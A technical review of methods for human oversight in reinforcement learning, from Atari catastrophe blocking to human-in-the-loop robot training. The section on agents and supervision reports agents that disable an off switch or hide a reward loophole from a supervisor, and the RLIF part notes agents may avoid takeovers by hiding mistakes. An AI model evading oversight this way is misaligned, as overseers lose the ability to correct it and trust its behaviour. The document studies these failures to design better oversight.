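The strongest reason to have a person block actions is that some dangerous actions are hard to define in code. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested human blocking on three Atari games. A person watched a slowed-down game for about four hours and stopped any action that would have led to a catastrophe. The system then substituted a safe action and penalized the agent. It also recorded every frame and whether the person had intervened. A classifier called the Blocker learned to imitate these decisions and took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, with the game at full speed.

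A missed catastrophe is worse than an unnecessary block, so the researchers set the Blocker's threshold to err toward blocking. One can start with a threshold that blocks almost anything doubtful and raise it until the agent has enough freedom to learn the game.

The researchers decided what would count as a catastrophe, and two of them acted as overseers. They counted only events that a player can avoid at the last moment, so the overseers didn't need to be good at the game.

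| Game | Catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 without oversight |

Without oversight, the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. In Pong, the Blocker also worked on agents it was not trained on, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

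### Blocking compared with penalties alone

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received penalties for catastrophes but could still cause them after the initial period of human blocking. This compares controlling actions with changing rewards more directly than the bandit experiments of Seraj and colleagues do, because here a bad action has consequences within the game.

The penalties greatly reduced the number of catastrophes, but the rate never seemed to approach zero, even in Pong and Road Runner, where a single penalty was larger than the total reward the agent could get in a game. The agents whose actions were blocked also scored better.

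The researchers traced the problem in Pong to forgetting. They counted how often an agent that had mastered the game still attempted a catastrophe while the Blocker was there to stop it. The normal agent made 0.012 attempts per episode. Making its choices deterministic raised the rate to 0.079. Stopping its learning instead lowered the rate to 0.003, and making both changes lowered it to zero. The agent's probability of taking a catastrophic action had been swinging between one in a billion and 30%. Once it had avoided the forbidden zone for long enough, later updates seem to have erased what it had learned about the zone, and it had to go back to relearn it.

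The Pong test used A3C, which learns from its latest steps without storing old ones, so other algorithms might forget less. But the result shows a weakness of penalties that doesn't depend on the expert's accuracy. The learner stops receiving the penalty as soon as it behaves well and can then forget what it learned, whereas a block stays in place even if the learner forgets.

### How the Blocker failed

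In Road Runner, the player runs from a coyote and collects points. Agents often learn to die at the right moment so that they can repeat part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented this at first, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker apparently didn't detect the danger in such an unusual position, and the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight.

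The researchers then looked through the 20,000 frames that the Blocker had learned from and spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels. After retraining, the average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

The twentyfold improvement shows how much harm a few human mistakes can do when a classifier copies them. An overseer who errs at random lets through an occasional catastrophe, but a classifier trained on those errors can permanently fail to block certain catastrophic actions, and a learner that gets more reward from those actions will tend to find them. The expert's overall accuracy is a poor measure of this risk, which depends on whether the errors cluster in situations the learner is rewarded for reaching.

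### The cost of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's working time as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person needs per frame, ρ is the number of frames they watch for each attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of attempted catastrophes the classifier needs as examples. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which comes to about 4.4 hours.

The estimate depends heavily on how often the agent misbehaves. After about 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the overseer had started with an agent this careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of uninterrupted watching. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the ledges it could fall from. The researchers estimated that overseeing it would take a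 year or more, and at the Pong rate of 0.8 seconds per frame it would take about two and a half years. All these figures assume that the overseer's attention never lapses.

Teaching a classifier what to block takes longer when the agent is safer to begin with. Saunders and colleagues suggest letting agents seek out catastrophes early, while a person is there to stop them, and calling the person only when the agent nears an unfamiliar situation. But the program that decides when to call must never miss a new danger.

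The problem remains in current work. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) trains a monitor to predict whether a humanoid robot could come to a safe stop from its present state. A robot that works well can nearly always stop safely, so states sampled evenly from normal operation include few failures and provide little information about the boundary between safe and unsafe states. The method gives the rare failures more weight in training and uses importance sampling to pick more of the informative states.

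### Choosing among restrictions that may be wrong

A restriction can also be too strict. A filter that refused every movement would prevent all accidents but make the machine useless, so tests have to measure both safety and usefulness. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) test both in a simulator, where a learned filter checks each push and brakes if it refuses one. They count how many runs end in contact with a wall or block, how many reach the goal, how many get stuck and how often the filter brakes.

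When nobody knows which restriction is right, the learner can try several. *Constraint Sampling Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Theocharous and colleagues, 2021) defines a restriction as a function that gives the allowed actions for each situation. A tutoring program, for example, might present only problems whose prerequisites the pupil has mastered. Experts may disagree about what the prerequisites are, so the method accepts many versions of the restriction and runs a separate learner under each. It can also include a learner with no restriction.

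Before each episode, the method chooses the learner with the highest value of

average return so far + c × √(log h / n)

where h is the number of episodes so far, n is how many of them this learner has run and c sets how much the method explores. The second term is large for learners that have had few chances. Suppose that after 100 episodes a restricted learner has run 90 times with an average return of 0.70, and an unrestricted one has run 10 times with an average of 0.45. With c = 1, their scores are about 0.93 and 1.13, so the unrestricted learner runs next. It would have to do badly in roughly ten more episodes before the restricted one got another turn.

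This caution is inefficient when there are a dozen learners, so Mu and colleagues added a rule for dropping them. The method removes a learner if its estimates have almost stopped changing, another learner has a higher average return, and a less restricted learner that allows everything it allows is still available. The last condition ensures that a mistaken removal never makes a good policy unreachable. It also prevents the method from ever dropping the unrestricted learner.

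All learners share their experience, but each trains only on the steps its own restriction allows. The table shows how many episodes each approach needed to reach 90% of the highest observed return.

| Simulated task | Constraint Sampling | Similar method that never drops a learner | No restriction | Best restriction, known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | 790 | 2,410 | about 16,000 | 360 |
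| Film recommendation | 1,408 | 1,402 | 2,160 | 0 |
| HIV treatment | 288 | 7,875 | 1,600 | 0 |

The advantage was largest in tutoring, where the learner had 51 problems to choose from and so had the most to gain from a shorter list. Films had only five genres, and dropping learners made no difference at this level of performance. But to reach 97% of the highest return, Constraint Sampling needed about 14,000 episodes, while the method that never drops a learner needed about 25,000.

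The HIV results show the danger of poor restrictions most clearly. Mu and colleagues describe every restriction in that task as worse than having none. The method that kept trying them took almost five times as long as a learner with no restrictions, while the method that dropped them was faster than both. But a learner using the best single restriction reached even the 97% mark from the first episode, which doesn't fit well with that description. Either that restriction was only slightly wrong, or the description and the table refer to different groups of simulated patients.

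In the tutoring task, the agent learned faster when choosing from five actions that included the best one than from the full set of 13, but it did worse with five that excluded the best action. An expert who can only rule out some actions therefore still helps, provided they don't rule out the best one.

These restrictions also came less directly from experts than the method's purpose suggests. An automatic procedure generated the 13 prerequisite graphs, and the HIV treatment rules were the best policies for other simulated patients. The film rules required some variety of genres, an idea from published research on recommendation systems. The experiments show that a learner can sort good restrictions from bad ones, but they don't show how good a teacher's or doctor's own rules would be.

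### Rules with exceptions

An earlier paper, *Discovery, Evaluation, and Exploration of Human Supplied Options and Constraints* (Rosalia, Tokadlı and colleagues, 2015), found that people's rules can be useful even if a learner shouldn't always follow them. The paper took advice from players' accounts in a user study of how people play Pac-Man. It turned "should do" advice into short ready-made sequences of moves and "don't do" advice into forbidden actions.

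Q-learning agents with advice from skilled players scored higher than those with advice from weak players, and both did better than agents with no advice. The skilled players' advice was about as useful as rules the researchers wrote.

The skilled players had two prohibitions, which were to avoid ghosts and not to leave a quarter of the board until all the food there was gone. Agents that always obeyed both did worse than agents that only avoided ghosts. But the players hadn't always kept to their rules, so the researchers let some agents break them part of the time. Agents that avoided ghosts and sometimes broke the quarter rule scored higher than agents without the quarter rule, by an estimated 5 to 277 points, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. Breaking the rule about ghosts led to very poor scores.

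The agents didn't work out when an exception was justified. Their chance of being free to break a rule rose steadily from 20% to 100% over 10,000 episodes. The gap became visible after about 4,000 episodes, when an agent was free to ignore the rule roughly half the time. The benefit may therefore have come from guidance that faded as the agent gained experience, which is a simpler explanation than the agent choosing when to break the rule. Testing an agent with a fixed chance of breaking the rule would help distinguish the two explanations.

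To find out which of two rules to relax, Rosalia and colleagues propose training one group of agents with both rules and one group with each rule alone, increasing the training time until the differences are statistically significant. If agents do better with only the ghost rule than with both, the quarter rule is the one to relax. The printed version applies the same test to both rules, so it would relax both or neither, and anyone using it must first correct that line. The procedure also needs many trial runs in which breaking a rule does no harm, which excludes most settings where safety rules matter.

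### Learning a restriction from a teacher

Sometimes the expert can judge examples but cannot state the rule behind them. A parent may know which films are unsuitable for a child without being able to define "unsuitable". Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2019), in *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems*, designed a method for contextual bandits called Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling. In a first phase, the learner makes choices and a teacher marks each one as allowed or forbidden. In a second phase the teacher is absent, and the learner picks the action with the highest value of

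σ × estimated reward + (1 − σ) × estimated acceptability

The designer sets σ between 0 and 1. At 0 the learner uses only the teacher's rule, and at 1 only the reward. The learner draws its estimates at random from the range of values it still considers plausible, so it sometimes tries actions whose value is uncertain.

In the film experiment, the learner received a film and chose which of 100 users to recommend it to. Suppose that a horror film has an estimated reward of 0.9 and an acceptability of 0.1 for a child, and 0.3 and 0.9 for an adult. At σ = 0.5, the adult scores 0.6 and the child 0.5, so the learner recommends the film to the adult. At σ = 0.75, the child scores 0.7 and the adult 0.45, so the learner recommends it to the child. A learned restriction of this kind is therefore a strong preference that a large enough reward can outweigh.

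In a second experiment, the learner chose doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The researchers invented a rule that patients with two particular features should not receive the drug. The table shows results after 100,000 teaching examples. Regret is the average per decision, and violations are totals over 50,000 film recommendations and 20,000 dosing decisions.

| σ | Films: regret | Films: violations | Warfarin: regret | Warfarin: violations |
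|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.277 | 0 | 0.755 | 143 |
| 0.25 | 0.222 | 5 | 0.525 | 170 |
| 0.5 | 0.193 | 212 | 0.392 | 4,151 |
| 0.75 | 0.181 | 2,417 | 0.367 | 4,997 |
| 1 | 0.181 | 27,654 | 0.367 | 5,114 |
| Exact rule as a mask | 0.229 | 0 | 0.526 | 0 |

At σ = 0.25, the learner rarely broke the rule in either task and did about as well as one that had the exact rule. At 0.5, it broke the rule in 0.4% of film recommendations but in about 21% of dosing decisions. The reward in the dosing task came from giving the right dose, so obeying the rule always meant giving up reward. A designer cannot reuse a value of σ from one application in another, and might discover that the value is wrong only after many violations, since nobody reports them in the second phase.

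The results also depended on how the learner chose its teaching examples. The figures in the table come from learners that chose at random while the teacher was present. Learners that tried to make allowed choices from the start did worse with films. Even at σ = 0 and with 100,000 examples, they later broke the rule 489 times. This is probably because a learner that mostly makes allowed choices rarely finds out what is forbidden, the same shortage of bad examples that meant Pong required so much oversight.

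Teachers can also convey limits without labelling examples. For instance, when a person takes over from a robot, the robot can infer which movements close to the person's own would have been acceptable.

### Asking for new actions

All these methods shorten a list of actions, but sometimes the list lacks a good one. A tutoring program can choose only among the hints that somebody has written, and the best of them may not be much help. Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Where to Add Actions in Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner ask an expert for a new action and studied which situation it should ask about. Their score for a situation s is

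(V_max(s) − V(s)) / (n + 2)

V(s) is an optimistic estimate of what the learner can achieve from s with its existing actions, V_max(s) is what it could achieve if a new action had the best possible outcome, and n is the number of actions it already has in s. The learner asks about the situation with the highest score.

Suppose a pupil is stuck on a fractions problem for which the program has one hint. The problem's current value is 4 and its possible value is 10, so its score is 6/3 = 2. A percentages problem has a current value of 1 and a possible value of 10, but experts have already written seven hints for it, so its score is 9/9 = 1. The program therefore requests a hint for the fractions problem. The percentages problem has more room for improvement, but seven hints have failed to achieve it, and an eighth is less likely to succeed.

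The optimistic estimate of V(s) stops the learner from asking too soon. If the learner has barely tried its existing hints, the estimate allows for the possibility that they may be good, which keeps the score low until the learner has tested them.

Mandel and colleagues ran the method on three simulated tasks with simulated experts, who supplied a new action every 20 episodes. The method earned more reward than asking about situations at random or about those the learner visited most often. In one task, asking about the most visited situations did worse than asking at random, because many of the requests were for situations where no better action existed.

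The method also worked with a poor expert, who was more likely to suggest actions with lower immediate rewards. The new actions lowered the list's average quality enough that a program choosing from it at random did worse than before. The learner still performed very well, since it could discard the bad suggestions and keep the rare good ones. An equally inaccurate expert would do far more damage with binding recommendations, which the learner must carry out, or with bans, which it cannot test. A poor new action wastes only the few attempts the learner needs to find out that it's poor, although in medicine or on a physical robot even one attempt may be too many.

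## What the learner learns when its action is replaced

Suppose a robot arm is about to push a plug down (action A). The operator shifts the arm left instead (action B), the plug slides in, and the reward is 1. The learner can handle this step in four ways. It can credit A, because it chose A, or credit B, because B moved the plug. It can also credit B and penalise A, assuming the operator would not have stepped in if A had been fine, or it can discard the step.

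The table shows the result for a learner that starts with an estimate of 0 for both actions and moves an estimate halfway towards each new result. The task ends after this step, so no later rewards count, and the penalty is −1.

| What the learner records | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Its next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit A | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Credit B | 0 | 0.5 | B |
| Credit B and penalise A | −0.5 | 0.5 | B |
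| Discard the step | 0 | 0 | Either |

Crediting A causes the same problem as crediting a long push that a shield had shortened. The arm learns to favour A and seems to have mastered the task until the operator leaves. The estimate still correctly predicts what happens when the arm proposes A with the operator present. That can be useful if the replacement is permanent, as with a safety filter that stays on the machine.

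Crediting B relies only on what happened. If the operator is wrong and the plug jams, the low reward counts against B. But the learner learns nothing about A. If it already estimated A at 2, it will propose A again, and the operator will have to correct it again.

Penalising A solves this problem, but it relies on the operator's judgement. Suppose A really earns 1 and B earns 0.5, and the operator needlessly interrupts A in a fraction f of attempts, with a penalty of 1 each time. The average result for A is then

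(1 − f) − f = 1 − 2f

This falls below 0.5 once f exceeds 0.25, so an operator who interrupts more than a quarter of good attempts teaches the learner to prefer the worse action.

Discarding the step avoids both kinds of error, but operators usually intervene where the learner is weakest, so the learner loses experience of the situations it most needs to practise.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey of methods that keep an agent from taking unsafe actions, describes similar options. A system can penalise the proposed action, store the safe action with its reward, or do both. According to the survey, storing the safe action may suit off-policy learning better than on-policy learning.

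### The correction an on-policy learner needs

REINFORCE, one of the on-policy learners that Seraj and colleagues tested, makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. The method depends on each action appearing as often as the policy would choose it. If the policy gives B a probability of 0.05, B should appear in about 5 steps out of 100, which gives its updates the right weight against the others. If the operator makes the arm carry out B in all 100 steps, the learner makes 100 updates in favour of B instead of about 5, so the uncorrected update is 20 times too large.

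The standard correction multiplies each update by an importance weight,

π(B) / μ(B)

where π(B) is the probability that the learner would have chosen B and μ(B) is the probability that the operator would. If the operator always chooses B in this situation, the weight is 0.05/1 = 0.05, which cancels the factor of 20. If the operator chooses B 80% of the time, the weight is 0.0625.

When the recommended set is binding, the learner can calculate μ exactly. If it picks between two recommended tags with equal probability, μ is 0.5 for each. If its own policy gave the chosen tag a probability of 0.01, the weight is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and the uncorrected update would be 50 times too large. With a human operator, nobody knows how likely that person was to shift the plug by exactly 3 mm, so the designer has to estimate μ or use a method that doesn't need it.

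The correction also removes much of the benefit of the advice, because an expert helps most by choosing actions that the learner would rarely try, and these actions get the smallest weights. If the operator always prevents A, the learner has no experience of A to weight, so it cannot calculate what A would have earned.

Q-learning doesn't need the weight, because it is off-policy. Some on-policy methods can also learn correctly from replaced actions.

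### The modified-action MDP

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, add one part to the MDP:

P_A(a | π, s)

A modified-action MDP specifies the probability that action a takes effect in situation s when the learner's policy is π. This equals the policy's own probability for a in an ordinary MDP, but an operator, a filter or a damaged motor can make it different in a modified-action MDP. It may also depend on the whole policy, as when a supervisor inspects or simulates the agent before letting it act.

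All the value-based learners in the analysis credit the action that took effect, but they differ in how they value the situation that follows. The SARSA rule uses the value of the next action, but "next action" is ambiguous when an operator may replace the learner's choice. Virtual SARSA uses the action its own policy would pick, and empirical SARSA uses the one actually carried out.

For example, an arm can approach a socket from the left or from the right. On the left, it could make a fast push worth 10, but the operator nearly always replaces this with a slow push worth 4. On the right, the best movement is worth 6, and the operator never interferes. The example assumes that the operator has let through enough fast pushes for the learners to have learned their value. With γ = 0.9 and no reward for the approach itself, the learners value the two sides as follows.

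| Learning rule | Value of left | Value of right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 9 | 5.4 | Left |
| Virtual SARSA | 9 | 5.4 | Left |
| Empirical SARSA | about 3.6 | 5.4 | Right |

Q-learning and virtual SARSA behave as if the operator did not exist. Langlois and Everitt prove that both converge to the best policy for the task without replacements. Virtual SARSA is an on-policy method, so the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning does not explain which learners ignore replacements. Leike and colleagues had suspected in 2017 that it did.

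Empirical SARSA accounts for future replacements but ignores the possibility that the current action will be replaced. It therefore avoids the left side, but still tries the fast push once it is there. Its equations do not always have a solution, and it converges only if they do.

Other methods, such as evolution strategies, compare whole policies by total reward and ignore how each step came about. They take full account of replacements and would also choose the right side, unless they found a version of the fast push that the operator did not stop.

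The proofs for Q-learning and both forms of SARSA require every action to take effect in every situation infinitely often. An operator who stops every fast push breaks this condition. Random exploration does not fix this, because the operator also stops the fast pushes that the arm tries at random.

### What the agents did about supervision

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways an agent may learn to avoid supervision. It can move to situations where it faces fewer restrictions, for example by disabling an off switch, or it can adjust its current behaviour so that the supervisor has no reason to step in. Empirical SARSA gives the agent an incentive to do the first, reward-maximising methods such as evolution strategies give it an incentive to do both, and Q-learning and virtual SARSA give it an incentive to do neither.

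Their experiments agreed with the theory. In one, the agent chose whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and the reward had a loophole in both. If the agent chose reality, a supervisor first simulated its policy, and stopped the real task if the simulated agent used the loophole. Q-learning and virtual SARSA chose the real task and tried to use the loophole, so the supervisor kept stopping them. Empirical SARSA chose the simulation, where nobody intervened, and used the loophole there. The evolution strategy behaved well when simulated and used the loophole in reality, which earned the highest reward.

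Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual SARSA arguably preferable here, even though they earned the least, because their behaviour reveals that the reward is faulty. The evolution strategy hid the fault from the supervisor.

Experiments in two small grid worlds showed the disadvantage of ignoring replacements. Q-learning and virtual SARSA left an off switch alone, as a designer would want, but also drank whisky that made their later movements random. Empirical SARSA and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. All four methods treat actions replaced by a supervisor the same way as actions replaced because of the whisky.

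The designer can separate machine faults from human takeovers by choosing which action to record. If the system stores the action the agent proposed, even Q-learning treats the replacement as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. The designer could therefore record proposed actions for faults and executed actions for takeovers. This works only if the replacement depends only on the situation and what the policy does in it, so it doesn't work with a supervisor who simulates the policy in other situations.

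When people supervise training but not later use, Q-learning and virtual SARSA are the natural choices, since the agent should neither rely on its supervisor nor avoid them. But an agent that ignores replacements also doesn't learn from them that its proposed action was bad. If the task reward doesn't reflect the damage a fast push does to the socket, Q-learning may keep proposing one for as long as the operator keeps stopping it. The designer then has to add a bad reward, as in the pruning protocol, which gives the agent a reason to avoid being stopped.

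The convergence proofs cover learners that keep a separate estimate for every situation and action. A robot with cameras uses a neural network, where changing one estimate also changes many others. The proofs therefore suggest, but do not guarantee, how such a robot will treat its operator.

### Imitating the correction

The simplest use of a takeover needs no reward at all. The learner copies what the operator did.

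In behaviour cloning, a robot learns by copying recorded demonstrations. A small error takes it into a situation that no demonstration covered, where it makes a larger error. The DAgger algorithm deals with this by letting the learner act and asking an expert to name the right action in the situations it reaches. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that the expert must then give labels without being fully in control. This can be dangerous, and people probably give worse labels when the machine does not seem to respond to them.

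In HG-DAgger, the person takes over completely, and the system records the situations and the person's actions during the takeover. It regularly retrains the policy on this data and the original demonstrations. In Kelly and colleagues' tests on simulated and real driving, HG-DAgger did better than DAgger and behaviour cloning.

The training objective for each stored action a_h is to minimise

−log π(a_h | s)

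The update makes the operator's exact movement more likely in situation s. It doesn't depend on whether the operator succeeded, so the learner copies a clumsy correction as closely as a good one. People also act partly from memory, as *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) notes, and may do different things when the same situation comes up twice, which gives the learner two exact targets for it.

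### Learning from sets of acceptable actions

*From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2025) still has the learner imitate the human, but without an exact target action. Its method, CLIC, turns each correction into a set of acceptable actions, which must include the human's action and exclude the robot's. CLIC assumes that the set contains at least one of the best actions.

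When the operator takes over, the set can be a ball around the operator's action, with radius

(1 − ε) × distance between the robot's action and the operator's

where the designer chooses ε between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot moves 2 mm to the right and the operator corrects this to 4 mm to the left. The two actions are 6 mm apart, so with ε = 0.5 the radius is 3 mm, and any movement between 1 and 7 mm to the left is acceptable. Later, in the same situation, the robot moves 6 mm to the left and the operator corrects this to 3 mm. The new set runs from 1.5 to 4.5 mm, which lies within the old one, so the acceptable range has halved. Exact imitation would have treated 4 mm and 3 mm as conflicting targets. As ε approaches 1, the ball shrinks to a point and the method becomes ordinary imitation.

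During training, CLIC multiplies the policy's current probability for each action by the degree to which the action belongs to the set, and moves the policy towards the result. If a policy gives 70% to a push, 20% to a shift and 10% to a rotation, and the correction rules out only the push, the new target keeps the policy's two-to-one preference for the shift over the rotation, with about 67% for the shift and 33% for the rotation.

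A person can also give a relative correction, such as "further left", which indicates a direction without a distance. Earlier methods converted this into an exact target slightly to the left of the robot's action. If the robot was at 0 and the best position is 10 mm to the left, a target of 1 mm is an improvement at first, but it pulls the robot back once it has reached 8 mm. CLIC can accept every action that is closer to the suggested action than to the robot's original one. This set includes both 8 and 10 mm, so the old correction doesn't pull the robot back later.

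Li and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated tasks with a scripted teacher. One type of noise added a random error to each of the teacher's actions, in proportion to the size of the correction. The table shows success rates averaged over the four tasks. Diffusion Policy is a widely used imitation method that can represent several good ways of doing a task.

| Method | Accurate takeovers | Noisy takeovers | Accurate directions only |
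|---|---|---|---|
| CLIC with balls | 97% | 93% | 0% |
| CLIC with directional sets | 95% | 91% | 93% |
| Diffusion Policy | 96% | 34% | 2% |
| HG-DAgger | 78% | 17% | Not tested |

When the teacher's takeovers were accurate, sets had little advantage over Diffusion Policy, because the teacher's exact action was a good target. The noise reduced the success of exact imitation by more than half but hardly affected CLIC. Sets therefore help most when the expert intends the right action but carries it out imprecisely, a kind of error that the single accuracy figure q does not describe.

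The shape of the set has to match the feedback. CLIC with ball-shaped sets failed completely when it received only directions. For example, a nudge from 0 to 1 mm produces a ball from 0.5 to 1.5 mm, which excludes the best position at 10 mm. Directional sets worked with every kind of feedback in the comparison, but the designer must choose how wide an angle to accept.

Li and colleagues also tested a method that learns only that the human's action is better than the robot's. Even with accurate takeovers, the method succeeded in 44% of attempts on one task and never on the other three. Learning that one action is better than another gives the robot very little information when there are thousands of other possible movements.

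### Storing the correction as experience

HIL-SERL, developed by Luo and colleagues at Berkeley, instead stores the operator's steps from a takeover and uses the task reward to determine their value. An image classifier gives a positive reward when the task looks complete and 0 otherwise.

The system keeps two stores of experience, one for demonstrations and one for the robot's practice. The operator's corrections go into both, while the robot's own steps go only into the practice store. Each training batch takes half its steps from each store. If the first store holds 2,000 steps and the second holds 20,000, a correction appears in training about 11 times as often as one of the robot's own steps. Corrections keep their influence as the robot's own experience accumulates, but the system never has to treat them as the right answer.

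When HIL-SERL updates its estimates, it values the next situation by the actions its current policy would take there, even if the operator was in control. Virtual SARSA does the same. In principle, the learner should therefore not credit its own policy with a rescue that only the operator could perform.

In practice, the learner may still credit its own actions with some of the operator's success. Luo and colleagues advise operators against repeatedly giving long interventions that end in success, because these make the learner overestimate values, especially early in training. This is probably because the training data for those situations contain good results from the operator's actions but few results from the learner's own, so the neural network gives the learner's actions equally high values. The team found that the robot learned faster when operators made specific corrections and otherwise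 let it explore.

HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 trials of each of the twelve individual tasks. The tasks included inserting computer parts, assembling a shelf, using two arms to fit a car dashboard, and flipping an object in a pan. Training took between 1 and 2.5 hours for eleven of the tasks and 6 hours for fitting a timing belt. These times include resets, planned stops and computation.

| Task | Training time | HIL-SERL | HG-DAgger |
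|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 100% | 29% |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 hours | 100% | 26% |
| Clipping a cable | 1.25 hours | 100% | 95% |
| Fitting a car dashboard | 2 hours | 100% | 41% |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 100% | 2% |

HG-DAgger had the same number of training episodes as HIL-SERL and a similar number of corrections, so most of the difference in their results came from how they used the human help. HG-DAgger's average success rate was 54% over the ten tasks in which operators corrected it. HIL-SERL also completed tasks faster, because its training gave more value to rewards that arrived sooner, while HG-DAgger was trained to imitate the operators and nothing in that training favored moving faster than they did.

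The corrections were essential for some tasks. Without them, the system's success rate fell to 48% for the memory card and 0% for the dashboard, even with 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to 30. It stayed at 100% for flipping the object, a motion too quick for an operator to correct.

### Treating the takeover as a bad reward

HIL-SERL needs a way to recognise success. *RLIF* (2023) removes this requirement by using the operator's decision to intervene as the reward signal. In a simple version, a step that causes the operator to take over earns −1, and every other step earns 0. Earlier steps that lead to a takeover also lose value, so the learner can identify the actions that caused the problem.

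This works even if the operator moves the arm badly, whereas HG-DAgger would copy a clumsy insertion. The timing of the takeover matters much more, because an operator who steps in out of impatience penalises an arm that was doing well.

Because this reward measures only whether the operator steps in, an arm that stands still earns a perfect score unless the operator also takes over when nothing happens. The reward also gives the agent a reason to avoid takeovers by any available means, including making mistakes that the operator can't see. Q-learning ignores replacements when they affect only the action, but it learns to avoid them once they also affect the reward.

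*Res-HIL* combines all three uses of a takeover. It trains an imitation policy on 20 demonstrations and then keeps that policy fixed. A second policy learns small corrections, which the system adds to the first policy's movements. If the imitation policy would move 5 mm to the left and the operator moves 8 mm, the second policy learns to add 3 mm. The system also adds the operator's steps to the stored experience and subtracts 0.018, 0.03 and 0.05, in that order, from the rewards for the three steps before a takeover.

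These penalties are tiny compared with the reward of 10 for success, and they apply only to the first two takeovers in an attempt. The designers kept them small so that an arm that needed frequent help would still aim for success. But they had a noticeable effect on the easiest of the five tasks, inserting a peg into a hole.

| Version of Res-HIL | Success | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 8 minutes |
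| Without the penalty before takeovers | 92% | Stopped at 30 minutes |
| Without imitation of the operator | 20% | Stopped at 30 minutes |

Imitation made the largest difference in this test. By copying the operator, the second policy gets a usable correction immediately instead of first having to discover one through reward. The test doesn't show whether imitation would limit the robot later, because an easy insertion leaves little room to improve on a human's movements.

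### A neighbourhood of human actions

ReF-HIL, which appeared in September 2026, addresses that later stage. Luo and colleagues at Tsinghua University (a different group from the developers of HIL-SERL) use human actions to determine where the robot searches for good movements, and the reward to determine which of them it takes.

The system first learns a reference policy from successful human experience and estimates how much that policy's actions are worth. Later training uses this estimate as a floor. It raises the robot's value for the reference action if that value falls below the floor, but doesn't lower it if the robot finds that the action is worth more. The floor helps especially with long tasks, because a reward that comes only at the end takes a long time to affect estimates for the first steps.

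A takeover lowers the values of the robot's preceding steps but not the value of the reference action. The operator can also mark a situation as unrecoverable. The system then sets that situation's value to the penalty for continuing until time runs out, which prevents the robot from heading there as if it could still succeed.

The second component is the Human Action Fence. A neural network learns a score H(s, a), which is high for actions close to those that people have taken in similar situations. An action is inside the fence if

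H(s, a) ≥ 0.9 × H(s, a_ref)

where a_ref is the reference action. The score falls off around each human action like a bell curve of width σ. If people had always taken exactly the reference action, the fence would include everything within about 0.46σ of it. If people had used two different movements, the fence could include an area around each.

Inside the fence, the robot takes whatever action has the highest estimated value. Outside it, the system ignores the learned estimate and uses

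value of the reference action − (c + distance²)

where c is the cost of one step and the distance is measured from the reference action. If the reference is worth 0.60, c is 0.01 and the distance is 0.3, the action is worth 0.50. No action outside the fence can therefore look better than the reference. This matters because neural networks often overestimate actions that the robot has never tried, and on a physical machine it is expensive to find out by trying them.

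Luo and colleagues compared the system with HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL and SiLRI, a method that varies how closely it imitates a correction. All four began with the same demonstrations. The table shows success rates over 60 attempts by each final policy.

| Task | ReF-HIL | HG-DAgger | SiLRI | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 100% | 86.7% | 55.0% | 16.7% |
| Unscrewing a cap | 100% | 76.7% | 36.7% | 1.7% |
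| Assembling gears | 95.0% | 38.3% | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| Inserting a plug | 91.7% | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Routing a two-branch cable | 95.0% | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |

The differences are much too large to be due to chance in the 60 attempts. But the reported spread covers only repeated tests of the same final policy, so it doesn't measure how much the results would change if the researchers trained each system again.

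Tests of each component show that both helped, though not equally or on every task. On cable routing, removing the value floor and the other value guidance reduced success from 95% to 46.7%, while removing only the fence reduced it to 76.7%. On gear assembly, however, success rose from 95% to 100% without the fence. The difference was only three attempts in 60, but attempts also took about half as long on average, which is stronger evidence that the fence was hindering the robot. Luo and colleagues suggest that a task needing only small adjustments gains little from restricted exploration, particularly if the human corrections are inconsistent.

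They also tested whether the robot should keep imitating people inside the fence. In one version, they added a penalty equal to the squared distance from the reference action. After about 70 minutes of training on cable routing, this version succeeded in 45% of attempts and still needed the operator for 11.3% of its steps. The version without the penalty had reached a 90% success rate and needed no help.

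A simple calculation shows how such a penalty limits improvement. Suppose the value of an action rises by 0.4 for each unit of distance from the reference, up to a best action at a distance of 0.4. With the penalty, the learner maximises

0.4d − d²

which has its peak at d = 0.2. The robot stops halfway to the best action, although the whole path may lie inside the fence.

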